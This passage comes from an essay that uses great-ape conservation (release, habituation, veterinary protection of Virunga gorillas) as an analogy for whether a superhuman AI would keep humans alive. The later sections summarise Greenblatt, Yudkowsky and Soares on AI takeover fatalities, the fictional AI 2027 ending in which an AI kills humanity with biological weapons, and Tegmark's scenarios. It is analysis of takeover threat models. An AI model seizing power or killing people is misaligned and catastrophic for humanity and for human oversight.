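A keeper can weigh release in the same way as the move from Alamogordo to Chimp Haven, although the risk of death is often much higher. If an ape survives release with probability *p* and otherwise dies soon after, the risk is worth taking for its welfare when life in the forest is at least 1/*p* times as good as life in captivity. Life in the forest has to be about 1.2 times as good if the chance of survival is 86%, the upper figure for Conkouati, 1.6 times as good if it is 62%, and five times as good if it is 20%, the lowest estimate for Sungai Wain.

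These thresholds are rough. The case for release is somewhat stronger because some of the apes would have died in captivity over the same years, and weaker if released apes die slowly from hunger or wounds. Still, the calculation shows how much the case for release depends on the alternative. Life in a forest could easily be five times as good as life in a tiny cage, but probably not five times as good as life on a wooded island with food, companions and a vet.

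The keeper usually controls how apes would live if they were not released. A centre that could afford a better enclosure can't use its small cages to justify a release that most of its apes would not survive. If it has nowhere better to keep them, the argument for risking release is much stronger.

Whether to release an ape also depends on whether freedom has value in itself, on which Cochrane and Gruen disagree. If it does, an ape gains something from release beyond its welfare, and a keeper may accept somewhat more risk to give it freedom. But an ape that dies within weeks has little time to benefit from freedom, so this reason for release is much stronger when the chance of success is good.

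Unlike a human prisoner, who could weigh the danger of leaving and decide for herself, a captive-raised ape doesn't know what is in the forest. Soft release, in which staff leave food at the site and stay nearby, partly makes up for this. The ape can explore for a few hours and come back, and staff can recapture it if it loses weight. This replaces one large risk with a series of smaller ones, although it will not save a male that meets a hostile group on his first day.

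Beck and colleagues suggest that a released ape's chances should ideally approach those of a wild ape of the same age and sex. They say this rarely happens without intensive training and later support. A keeper who cannot meet that standard but can offer a spacious sanctuary should probably keep the ape. A keeper who does release it owes it help for at least the first year, because captivity left it without the skills it needs.

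### Which generation becomes independent

Apes raised by people can regain a great deal of independence within their lifetimes. At Conkouati and in Guinea, many found food, lived outside enclosures for years and had young. In *Successful reproduction in wild-released orphan chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)*, Goossens, Setchell and colleagues used genetic tests to show that a released male had fathered a released female's infant. But many of the males at Conkouati survived only because veterinarians treated them, so they still depended on the people who had released them.

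Released apes may also remain comfortable around humans. In The Independent's *Birth of hope*, the head of the gorilla programme said the animals were unperturbed by his staff and their offspring needed to "re-learn to fear humans". This may be easier for the offspring, which have never depended on a person for milk and grow up in the forest with mothers that can already feed themselves.

Where people keep putting out food, young orangutans born to released mothers can learn to wait at a platform, as their mothers did. They can become independent only if the forest provides enough food and people stop supplying it.

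The strongest evidence of full recovery comes from Rubondo Island in Lake Victoria. Between 1966 and 1969, 17 chimpanzees aged 4 to 12 from European zoos were released there, with little preparation and little help afterwards. Their descendants form a self-sustaining population, and in 2010 Humle and colleagues knew of no other chimpanzee reintroduction that had achieved this. The island covers 240 square kilometres, less than half of what Beck and colleagues think such a population would probably need, but it has plenty of fruit all year.

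All 17 chimpanzees had been born in the wild, so the favourable site was not their only advantage. Most of those released in Guinea were also born in the wild, and the two born at the sanctuary left with ten wild-born companions. The gorillas at Tshiaberimu had a silverback to copy. Apes from zoo families have a much shorter record. Perth Zoo sent three orangutans to a forest in Sumatra. By the time Palmer wrote, one had died of a snake bite, trackers had lost another, and they were still following the third.

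## Whether managed wild apes remain wild

Whether managed apes are still wild depends on what "wild" means. After an orangutan is released into a forest, trackers may still follow it and people may leave out fruit for it. Many apes that have never been in captivity also have people near them every day. In the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, rangers guard most of the gorillas and vets treat sick ones in the forest.

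### Three senses of wild

"Wild" can mean undomesticated. People domesticate a population by breeding it over many generations and changing its inherited traits, whereas taming changes one animal within its lifetime. People have tamed many great apes but have never domesticated any, so Manno, a chimpanzee who learned to smoke in an Iraqi zoo, was as undomesticated as any chimpanzee in a forest.

"Wild" can also mean unaffected by humans. Probably no living ape is wild in this sense. Climate change affects even populations that tourists and researchers cannot reach, according to State of the Apes' *Managing Ape Health*.

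"Wild" could instead mean that an animal directs its own life. It finds its own food and largely decides where it goes, whom it lives with and whether it mates. An ape can control these things to different degrees, with more control over its food, for example, than over its company.

Animals are often wild in one of these senses but not another. A feral horse directs its own life even though its ancestors were domesticated. A zoo gorilla is undomesticated but doesn't direct its own life. The chimpanzees of Rubondo Island live there only because people released their ancestors, so humans have affected them a great deal, but they feed themselves and choose their own companions.

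### How apes get used to people

Before anyone can guard or treat wild gorillas at close range, the gorillas have to tolerate people nearby. To habituate them, a team follows a group's trail day after day, each time letting the animals see it and staying for a while without feeding or threatening them. Primates usually call, watch, threaten or retreat at first. According to *Risk perception and terrestriality in primates*, these reactions weaken with each encounter until the animals treat observers as a neutral part of their surroundings. Great apes take at least two to five years to habituate, but researchers have published few accounts of the process.

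*The Habituation Process in Two Groups of Wild Moor Macaques (Macaca maura)* describes habituation as a process in which people and animals adapt to each other. However, only the people decided to begin it. State of the Apes' *Ape Health and Ethics* suggests that habituation may itself be harmful, since frequent human presence can keep unhabituated apes stressed for a long time.

Habituation can also change where apes go. At first they move away from observers, but later they may be less reluctant to enter places where people live. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* (Ryan and Walsh, 2011) lists habituation among the reasons apes leave protected areas to look for food.

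An ape that no longer fears trackers may not fear armed people either. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) found in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* that people had killed 26 habituated gorillas between 1967 and 2008, 12% of all known deaths in the habituated groups. Militias shot 15, villagers and poachers killed eight, and three died in snares set for other animals. These figures do not show how many gorillas would have died if they had stayed afraid of people.

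Disease is the other danger. Common human respiratory viruses can infect great apes and spread among them without first mutating, according to the 2026 paper *Outbreaks of human respiratory syncytial virus in wild gorillas highlight the importance*. Visitors to the Virunga gorillas are supposed to stay at least seven metres away, but dense vegetation and the gorillas' movements can make this difficult. Ryan and Walsh add that guides hoping for tips have an incentive to let tourists get too close. By 2011, nobody had published evidence on how well masks, distance rules or time limits worked.

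It is hard to say how much habituation adds to the risk of disease, because researchers have less data on unhabituated apes for comparison. *Human-Borne Pathogens* reviewed 43 studies of human infections in wild great apes, and 76% covered only habituated populations, while 7% covered only unhabituated ones.

Governments accept these risks partly for the money. Nearly 20,000 tourists visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million.

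### Guards and vets in the forest

A separate team guards each habituated group in the Virungas during daylight. When Robbins and colleagues wrote, the area had more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. That is at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas across the gorillas' 450 square kilometres. The staff also patrolled the rest of the forest and confiscated more than 1,500 snares a year.

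Gorilla Doctors provides the veterinary care. The organisation began in 1986 with one vet in Rwanda, after the primatologist Dian Fossey asked for a programme to treat gorillas injured by snares or sick with what she suspected were human diseases. Its vets visit groups regularly and observe every gorilla from at least ten metres away, checking its weight, breathing, coat, face, droppings and behaviour. If trackers report a problem, the vets return to watch the animal more closely.

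Under the rule given in Gorilla Doctors' *Our Hospital is the Forest*, vets and park authorities may intervene if an illness or injury is life-threatening or if people may have caused it. In a partial intervention, a vet fires a dart containing medicine. In a full intervention, the vet anaesthetises the gorilla and treats it by hand while trackers keep the rest of the group away. An intervention costs $3,800 on average, including follow-up visits.

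Gorilla Doctors' *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) covers about 800 habituated mountain and Grauer's gorillas. In the year to June 2025, the vets carried out 400 health checks and 58 interventions, 43 of them by dart alone. They treated 28 cases of intestinal parasites, 10 injuries, 8 respiratory illnesses and 8 other illnesses, and removed four snares. Even if every intervention was on a different gorilla, more than nine in ten went untreated that year.

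People caused the four snare injuries and may have caused some of the infections, but most of the ten other injuries probably came from fights between gorillas. In an older interview, Gorilla Highlands' *This Gorilla Was in Serious Trouble But Then …*, a vet said the team had not intervened for wounds from fights or ailments of old age. The rule then already allowed treatment for anything life-threatening, so the vets seem to have changed how they apply the rule rather than the rule itself.

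Treating such wounds can also affect the rest of the group. In Bwindi, the Ugandan forest that holds most of the other mountain gorillas, a silverback named Tabu was severely wounded in a fight with Rwamutwe, the dominant male of his group. Vets treated Tabu and he recovered. If he would otherwise have died, the vets saved a possible rival to Rwamutwe. State of the Apes mentions such effects on a group's natural dynamics as an ethical problem, though avoiding them by letting Tabu die of an infected wound would have been harsh.

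### Growth with and without close protection

All gorillas in the Virungas benefit from patrols and law enforcement, but only the habituated ones have daily guards and veterinary care. Robbins and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of the extra protection.

The number of habituated gorillas grew by 6.6% a year between 1967 and 2008, partly because people kept habituating more groups. After correcting for this and for gorillas that moved between groups, Robbins and colleagues found that the habituated population grew by 4.1% a year, while the unhabituated population shrank by 0.7% a year.

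A population that grows at a yearly rate *r* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years. At 4.1% a year, this is 0.693 ÷ 0.0402, or about 17 years. If the population is shrinking, *r* is negative and the formula gives the halving time with a minus sign.

| Virunga gorillas | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| Habituated | +4.1% | Doubles in 17 years |
| Habituated, if every treated gorilla had died | +2.2% | Doubles in 32 years |
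| Whole population | +1% | Doubles in 70 years |
| Unhabituated | −0.7% | Halves in 99 years |

Robbins and colleagues estimated how much veterinary care contributed to growth (second row). Vets had intervened 112 times: 42 for snares, 42 for respiratory disease and 28 for other conditions. If all those gorillas had died instead, growth would have been 1.9 percentage points lower. The gap in growth between habituated and unhabituated gorillas was 4.8 points, so veterinary care could explain up to 40% of it.

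Some of the treated gorillas would probably have survived anyway. In a second model, Robbins and colleagues assumed that only half would have died without treatment, which roughly halved the vets' estimated effect. The vets would then account for closer to 20% of the gap. But they usually waited to treat a gorilla until its condition seemed life-threatening, so the higher figure could still be right.

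Robbins and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap mainly to guards protecting gorillas from poachers, a conclusion they reached after ruling out other causes. Females in areas with more food did not reproduce significantly better, and in simulations chance could account for only a small part of the difference. But the groups to be habituated were not chosen at random. Guarding some groups may also have pushed poachers towards the others, which would make the benefit to the whole population smaller than the gap suggests. Conservation Evidence notes that the study does not separate the effects of the various protective measures.

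Later counts fit the same pattern. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif mountain gorilla* reports that nearly all the population growth up to 2016 came from habituated groups, although differences in vegetation may also have contributed. The latest published total for the two mountain gorilla populations is 1,063, according to Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population*.

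### Crowding and the killing of infants

Protection has not enlarged the forest much, and violence between groups has slowed the gorilla population's growth. Caillaud, Eckardt and colleagues (2020), in *Violent encounters between social units hinder the growth of a high-density mountain gorilla population*, analysed 50 years of records from the part of the Virungas that Fossey's research centre monitors. In 2006, the gorillas there lived in three very large groups with unusually many young males. The groups began to split in 2007, and the number of groups tripled. Farms to the east, volcanoes to the north and west, and other gorillas on most sides left the new groups few places to go.

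Encounters between groups became about three times as common. When an encounter turns violent, males often attack the other group's infants, and the share of infants killed each year rose from 2% in 2000–2006 to 9% in 2007–2017. Seven adult males died of wounds from such encounters in 2007–2017, compared with one in 2000–2006.

The area's growth rate fell from 5.05% in 2000 to 2.37% in 2017, which lengthened the doubling time from 14 years to 30. Infants made up about 22% of the population, so the extra killings reduced growth by (9% − 2%) × 22%, or 1.54 percentage points, which is 57% of the fall. This share is imprecise because the true growth rate in 2017 could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 4.4%.

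The number of gorillas per square kilometre does not explain the killings well. Some groups moved south and that number fell by 30%, but the number of groups per square kilometre stayed about two to three times as high as in 2006. Sixty gorillas in six groups may therefore need more room than sixty in three.

More encounters also gave females more opportunities to change groups, and changing groups delayed their next birth. *Cascading effects of social dynamics on the reproduction, survival, and population growth* found a delay of seven and a half months for females that changed groups once and a year and a half for those that changed twice or more. Between 2007 and 2018, females took over two years longer than before to produce an offspring that survived infancy.

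Male gorillas killed infants long before people began protecting gorillas, so the killings do not show that the gorillas have stopped being wild. The killings were probably more frequent because people had protected a growing population in a forest surrounded by farms. Managers could try to reduce them by keeping groups apart or moving some gorillas elsewhere, but they would then be deciding which gorillas live near each other, much as a zoo does. More forest would give the groups room to avoid each other without anyone directing them. In Mongabay's *Mountain gorilla reproduction slows with female transfers, study shows* (2022), Morrison, who worked on the study, said that slower population growth might become normal unless the gorillas' habitat could expand.

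### Four difficult cases

Gorilla Doctors' *Gorilla Guardians* recounts how trackers in Bwindi found Shida, an adult female nursing an infant, caught in a wire snare. They cut the wire from the tree, but it stayed embedded in her arm. In such a rescue, the vet fires an anaesthetic dart out of the silverbacks' sight, removes the wire, treats the wound, wakes the gorilla and watches until it is back with its group. The work on Shida took an afternoon, and she had no say in it. But a gorilla caught in a snare can lose a limb or die, and afterwards she could return to feeding and travelling as before.

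At Gombe, Jane Goodall's team began giving chimpanzees bananas in the early 1960s to draw them to where people could watch them. Crowding at the feeding site led to more fights, so the team later cut back the feeding, which ended in 2000. Some critics blamed the bananas for killings between communities in the 1970s. *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts* (Wilson et al., 2014) compared 18 chimpanzee communities and found that human impacts, including feeding, did not explain how often chimpanzees killed each other. The bananas influenced where the Gombe chimpanzees spent their time and whom they met, but the chimpanzees still found other food, chose their own mates and left when they liked.

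Suppose a vet vaccinates a gorilla against Ebola with a dart. The gorilla feels a sting, needs no anaesthetic and carries on with its day. An edible vaccine might even reach gorillas that have never seen a person. Humans would have affected these gorillas, and perhaps saved their lives, without taking over any of their daily decisions.

A released orangutan that still eats fruit from a platform is harder to classify. If it forages for most of its food and visits the platform by choice, it directs its own life about as much as the Gombe chimpanzees did. If it would starve without the fruit, people control something it needs every day and can influence where it goes by moving the platform. Staff could find out which is true by gradually reducing the food and checking whether the orangutan keeps its weight.

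| Case | Undomesticated | Unaffected by humans | Directs its own life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorilla freed from a snare | Yes | No | Yes, except during treatment |
| Gombe chimpanzee during the banana feeding | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Ape vaccinated against Ebola | Yes | No | Yes |
| Released orangutan that is still fed | Yes | No | Partly, if it cannot live without the food |

Only self-direction separates these cases. It is therefore the most useful sense of "wild" for judging what a keeper's help costs the animal.

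### How much help is compatible with wildness

The philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, in *Zoopolis* (2011), argue that communities of wild animals have a kind of sovereignty because they are competent to find food, raise young and deal with ordinary dangers in their own territory. Humans should therefore not take their land or run their affairs. Humans may still help, as one country may help another after an earthquake, provided that the community can continue to live in its own way. Removing a snare easily meets this condition, and vaccinating against a catastrophic epidemic probably does too, but permanently feeding a community that could feed itself would not. Habituating gorillas for tourism is also hard to justify on this view, unless it is the only way to pay for their protection, because it brings people into their territory mainly for human benefit.

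Oscar Horta objects in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature* (2013) that most wild animals die soon after birth, often painfully. If most of a country's children starved or were eaten, few people would call the country competent and leave it alone. The objection is powerful for frogs and fish, which have huge numbers of young, but weaker for great apes, which have few young and raise many of them to adulthood. Even so, with a yearly infanticide rate of 9%, respecting the gorillas' way of life does little for their infants.

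Ryan and Walsh are more concerned with whether populations survive. Over two decades, Ebola had killed roughly a third of the world's gorillas, by their account. To estimate how long a population would need to recover from an outbreak, they used a standard model in which growth slows as the forest fills up:

*N* next year = *N* + 0.037 × *N* × (1 − *N*/400)

Here *N* is the number of gorillas, 3.7% is the maximum yearly growth rate, and 400 is the assumed limit on how many gorillas Bwindi can support. The model starts with 320 gorillas. A respiratory outbreak that killed 4% would leave 307, and recovery would take five years because the population would grow by only two or three gorillas in the first year. An Ebola outbreak that killed 96% would leave 13, and recovery would take 131 years. The Bwindi population has since reached 459, which suggests that the limit of 400 was too low. With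 a limit of 500, recovery from Ebola would still take more than a century, and a group that small might well die out first.

Ryan and Walsh therefore want conservationists to treat and vaccinate wild apes. They found licensed human vaccines for 16 of the 22 infections they considered, many costing only a few dollars a dose. Vaccinating by dart risks injury, and the live, weakened virus in some edible vaccines might cause illness or mutate. People might also have to put out 100 to 1,000 edible doses for each one an ape ate.

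Some conservationists would fight only the diseases that humans introduce, to preserve a natural balance. Ryan and Walsh reply that logging, mining and hunting have already upset the balance so much that it is no longer clear what "natural" means. This is a good answer to someone who wants apes to be unaffected by humans, but it sets no limit on what managers may do. If the aim is to help populations recover from losses, managers have as much reason to prevent infant killing as disease, and they also have a reason to separate fighting groups. Protecting the apes' self-direction would provide a limit. It would allow managers to vaccinate gorillas but not to move them, because moving them takes away their choice of company.

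Irus Braverman, a legal scholar, questions whether there is a clear line between managed and wild animals. In *Wild Life* (2015), she describes zoos and wild habitats as one continuum of management, in which conservationists increasingly use the same expertise and techniques in both. The Virungas fit this description well. Vets there take X-ray machines and gas anaesthesia into the forest, and some of the gorillas at Mount Tshiaberimu came from a sanctuary.

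But the amount of management is a poor measure of how much people control an animal's life. Kazahi, a gorilla in Bwindi, changes groups whenever he is uncomfortable with a leader, according to one of the vets who monitor him. Erika and Moni, the chimpanzees that joined the colony at Arnhem, changed groups because a breeding programme moved them. Kazahi may have as many people watching him as they do, but he decides whom he lives with. There can be important differences along a continuum, and Braverman's account describes conservationists' work more convincingly than it does the animals' lives.

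Conservation biologists call a species conservation-reliant if it needs continuing help even after its numbers have recovered. Scott, Goble and colleagues (2010), in *Conservation-reliant species and the future of conservation*, judged that 84% of the species listed under the United States Endangered Species Act were conservation-reliant. Mountain gorillas seem to be too, since the unhabituated groups declined even with regular patrols. A population can rely on people while most of its members never need a vet, so conservation reliance is compatible with self-direction.

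The term's main weakness is that it makes the need for help sound like a deficiency in the species. A zoo gorilla relies on its keepers because it cannot get food without them. A gorilla in the Virungas can feed itself, and relies on rangers mostly because other people set snares, carry guns and farm up to the edge of the forest. Teaching the gorilla new skills would not make the rangers unnecessary, but less poaching and more forest would reduce its reliance on people.

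## Whether a superhuman AI would keep humans alive

Mountain gorillas survive partly because enough people wanted them to and paid for guards and vets. An AI with ultimate control over humans might have no such wish to keep them alive. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers a scenario in which misaligned AIs (those that seriously violate their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. He expects that if these AIs had no reason to keep humans alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

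Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic than Greenblatt, but they agree with him on this point. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they expect an AI to pursue something that looks pointless to humans, with human extinction as a side effect. Similarly, people who clear a forest for oil palms need not be hostile to orangutans. Anyone who predicts that an AI would keep humans alive therefore has to explain why.

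### Motives for keeping humans

Humans have had several reasons for keeping apes, and most have a rough counterpart for an AI.

| Possible motive for an AI | Comparable reason for keeping apes | What would satisfy the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Slight concern for humans | People pity orphaned apes and pay for sanctuaries | Humans who live well, if the concern is of the right kind |
| Curiosity | Researchers want to study apes | Some living subjects, or good records |
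| Trade or promises | Rwanda earns money from gorilla tourism, and American law promised laboratory chimpanzees a retirement | Whatever the other party wants or was promised |
| Caution about being judged | Zoos changed under public pressure | Treatment that the judge would accept |
| Goals that refer to humans in a distorted way | Owners dress infant chimpanzees as children | Anything that resembles humans in the way the AI cares about |

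A species can stop being useful and still be cared about. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that horses lost their economic role but are still around because some people enjoy having them. For humans to survive the same way, an AI would have to enjoy having them around more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

Curiosity about humans offers them less protection. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that a superintelligence could investigate the world without feeling curious, much as a chess program wins without wanting to win. If it did value interesting things, it could probably build minds that interested it more than humans do. If it valued humans as part of its own history, it might be satisfied with a file recording how their atoms were arranged. Researchers were interested in laboratory chimpanzees, but this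 did not guarantee the chimpanzees a good life.

Humans who had lost all power would have little to offer, so Greenblatt mainly considers trade between the AI and others. An AI spreading through space might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. He also considers acausal trade, in which two parties who never communicate each predict what the other would do and help the other, expecting help in return.

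An AI might also keep humans alive because it promised to before it took power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that people who rely on the goals of powerful AIs for survival should try to cooperate with them and make them happy to coexist. No court could enforce a promise against an all-powerful AI the way a judge could enforce the CHIMP Act against NIH, so a promise would help only if the AI cared about keeping it or expected to gain by doing so.

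An AI might also spare humans in case someone was judging it, for example if it suspected that it was inside a simulation whose makers would reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt mentions this possibility but finds it unclear how it would work out. The AI would have to guess at the standards of judges who might not exist, whereas zoos could see their critics and find out what they wanted.

### The cost of keeping humans

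Greenblatt's main argument for survival is that keeping humans alive would take a very small share of an AI's resources. It would mainly delay the AI, which would have to build shelters and gather people into them before its industry made the Earth uninhabitable. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would eventually spread to other galaxies, and because space is expanding, some galaxies would pass out of reach during any delay. But the AI could go on collecting resources for billions of years, so he estimates that it would probably lose well under a billionth of the total.

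The resources an AI would need depend on what it preserves. Leaving the Earth in good condition would take more than building shelters, though probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running the copies as software, might take about a trillionth. An AI with only a very slight motive to keep humans alive might therefore put them in a shelter on a planet whose oceans had boiled away, which is more like an indoor enclosure than a reserve. Greenblatt says that even giving humans a whole star in the long run would take almost nothing compared with what the AI would lose from the initial delay.

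He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least this small motivation, either because they cared or because someone else gave them an incentive. If they had it, he thinks there is about a 20% chance that it would not be enough. The probability that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimates about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

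An AI with a small motive to keep humans alive might still fail to do so. It might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing one another and be unable to agree to slow down. Or an AI might never get round to acting on the motive. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny aims that take few resources and have little to do with the rest of their work. The Liberian chimpanzees depended on an aim of this kind when the New York Blood Center stopped paying for their food.

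A commenter on the post adds that the AI might care about humans no more than about whales or chimpanzees. Humans would then be only a small part of what it wanted to protect, and protecting all of it would take far more resources. Greenblatt accepts the point but thinks it more natural for an AI to care most about what humans want.

### How most people could die anyway

Greenblatt thinks a takeover could also kill people in ways other than industrial expansion. His estimates all assume that misaligned AIs have taken over, and the one in the last row also assumes that industrial expansion has not already wiped humans out.

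| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| The AI wants to kill people or change them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected share of people killed is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent, for example by rewiring their brains to approve of the change.

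Slight concern for humans would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might worry that people would launch missiles or build a rival AI, and it could remove that threat with a pandemic. Greenblatt replies that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people, and that an AI may do better to gain power gradually and keep some human allies. Several commenters object that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule, which an AI would not need. This objection is good once the AI has enough robots to run an economy, but until then it would need human workers, so a mass killing might ruin its plans.

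Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and he later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity at about 35%. He also gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would care enough about humans for the humans' own sake to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to them.

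The case for human survival therefore depends heavily on trade. Greenblatt thought it about 75% likely that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans, but only if they cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If there is an even chance that both conditions hold, trade would supply a motive about 38% of the time. If trade and concern were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 minus the chance that both are absent (0.65 × 0.62), or about 60%, well below his original 85%. It would be lower if they tended to fail together, and Greenblatt agrees that they are linked. If kindness towards weaker beings is rare, AIs are less likely to feel it and aliens are less likely to trade for it.

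### Whether slight concern leads to a slight share

One commenter thinks an earlier step in the argument is wrong. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI might prefer to use those stars for something other than keeping humans alive. Unless they want variety, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches instead of spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples.

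The disagreement is about the form of the AI's preferences. Suppose keeping humans costs an amount *c* out of total resources *R*.

- If every unit of resources is worth the same amount *u* to the AI, and keeping humans is worth *v*, it keeps them only if *v* > *u* × *c*. The total *R* makes no difference.
- If the AI sets aside a fixed share *w* of its resources for humans, it keeps them if *w* > *c*/*R*. When *c*/*R* is a billionth, a very small share is enough.

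An AI with the first kind of preference might value humans as much as a thousand stars and still let them die to gain a galaxy. It would make the same choice whether it expected to own ten galaxies or a billion.

Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means being willing to spend about a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would probably not keep humans. But he thinks the other kind of concern is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The commenter agrees that humans can behave this way but doubts that AIs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for success at tasks, generally would.

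Greenblatt's conclusion follows from his definition, but the argument then depends mostly on the claim that AIs would care in this particular way. Keeping humans alive would take few resources, so a weaker preference of either kind could be enough, but that is no reason to think an AI would have such a preference at all.

### Preferences for something other than living, free humans

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that even an AI that set aside a share of its resources for humans might not spend it on anything humans would want. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from everything mentioned in their training data, but suppose for the sake of argument that an AI ends up caring slightly about "free people getting what they want".

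Yudkowsky and Soares give examples of the many ways an AI could care a little about people, without predicting any of them. The AI might grant every wish within some budget, including a wish for humanity to end. It might let people change over the centuries but steer the changes towards its own tastes, or enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

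The AI's other preferences could also distort its concern for humans. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat their hosts alive, if they had the power. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to alter them first. Keepers already do something milder to apes, as when zoo staff dressed Manno in children's clothes.

An AI with real affection for humans might not keep them alive either. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* considers a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog. Breeding has made dogs respond strongly to human faces and rarely attack people unprompted. But a superintelligent dog might replace humans with better owners, who would play with it more and love it more.

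Whether a superhuman AI would keep humans alive depends largely on whether it cares about particular people or about having beings of a certain kind. A sanctuary cares for individual orphaned apes, while a zoo breeding programme aims to maintain a population. An AI that cared about humans in the second way could preserve humanity for a very long time while treating each person as replaceable, and it might eventually prefer an improved version of humans.

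Greenblatt thinks AIs could plausibly come to respect the actual wishes of existing people, because humans show some respect for one another's wishes. Such an AI would have a reason not to replace or edit anyone who objected. A commenter replies that humans are a single example, and that minds formed under different conditions may not share any particular human value. Another commenter suggests that even well-disposed aliens might give humans "a pretty nice zoo" that also served some other purpose.

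Yudkowsky and Soares think humans are unlikely to stay alive and free under any of these motives. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, though they add that their book's title doesn't claim complete certainty. The most plausible way they see for humans to go on living, which they don't consider a happy ending, is that aliens buy a record of Earth from the AI and run digital copies of people for their own purposes.

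### The "race" ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future, has an ending in which the United States and China race to build superhuman AI. Their AIs arrange a peace deal and design a joint successor, Consensus-1. It is supposedly built to help both countries flourish, but it inherits its designers' distorted values. For a while, people live very well. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people with no useful work receive a luxurious income.

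By early 2030, the robot economy has run out of room. Consensus-1 builds around humans for about three months, then decides they are too much of an obstacle. It kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for future study or revival. Consensus-1 thus preserves a record of humanity, out of curiosity or for a possible later trade, without saving anyone's life.

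By the end of the scenario, the AI has also engineered human-like creatures that spend their days approving of its work. This fits the argument about distorted preferences, because an AI that had learned in training to seek human approval could get it more reliably from creatures designed to approve than from people, who sometimes object. Someone who saw only these creatures might conclude that the AI was fond of humans.

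This is a story, so it is no evidence that an AI would behave this way. It does show that even if keeping humans alive takes few resources, the AI must be willing to use them. Greenblatt estimates that Consensus-1 could probably have moved everyone into shelters in less than a month.

### Who decides in Tegmark's scenarios

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark imagines AIs with stronger or stranger motives and describes 12 possible futures, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises. In the zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In the benevolent dictator scenario, everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, but most people think this is a good thing. In the protector god scenario, an AI makes people happier in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and hides so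 well that many doubt it exists.

The summaries don't say who makes the six decisions that distinguish one ape's situation from another's, but they suggest the following answers.

| Decision | Zookeeper | Benevolent dictator | Protector god |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | AI | People, within the AI's rules | People |
| Movement | AI | People, within the AI's rules | People |
| Company | AI | People, within the AI's rules | People |
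| Breeding | AI | People, unless the AI sets limits | People |
| Medical treatment | AI | People, within the AI's rules | People, perhaps with unseen help |
| Leaving | AI | AI | AI, though many people don't know it |

In the protector god scenario, the AI leaves most daily decisions to people, but the scenario guarantees only that they feel in control. A chimpanzee would feel in control too if it pressed a button at ten every morning, just as a timer opened the door. If the AI secretly arranged which human plans succeeded, people could be wrong about how much they controlled, with no easy way to find out.

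In all three scenarios, the AI decides whether humans may leave for another star, and this would probably be the hardest decision for it to give up. Providing humans with food and space would use almost none of its resources. But people who left might one day build a rival AI, so even an AI that was generous in every other way would have a reason to stop them.

Innovation Vista's summary of the book classes the zookeeper, the protector god and the benevolent dictator as friendly AIs. The zookeeper is friendly only in that it wants some humans to exist, which a slight or distorted motive could explain. The other two would need to care a good deal about how human lives go.

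Tegmark also asked readers which future they would prefer. The published results of his *Superintelligence survey* (2017) cover the first 14,866 respondents. They chose to answer a survey that accompanied his book, so they may differ a great deal from the general public. Their preferences are also no guide to what an AI would do.

### What evidence could bear on the dispute

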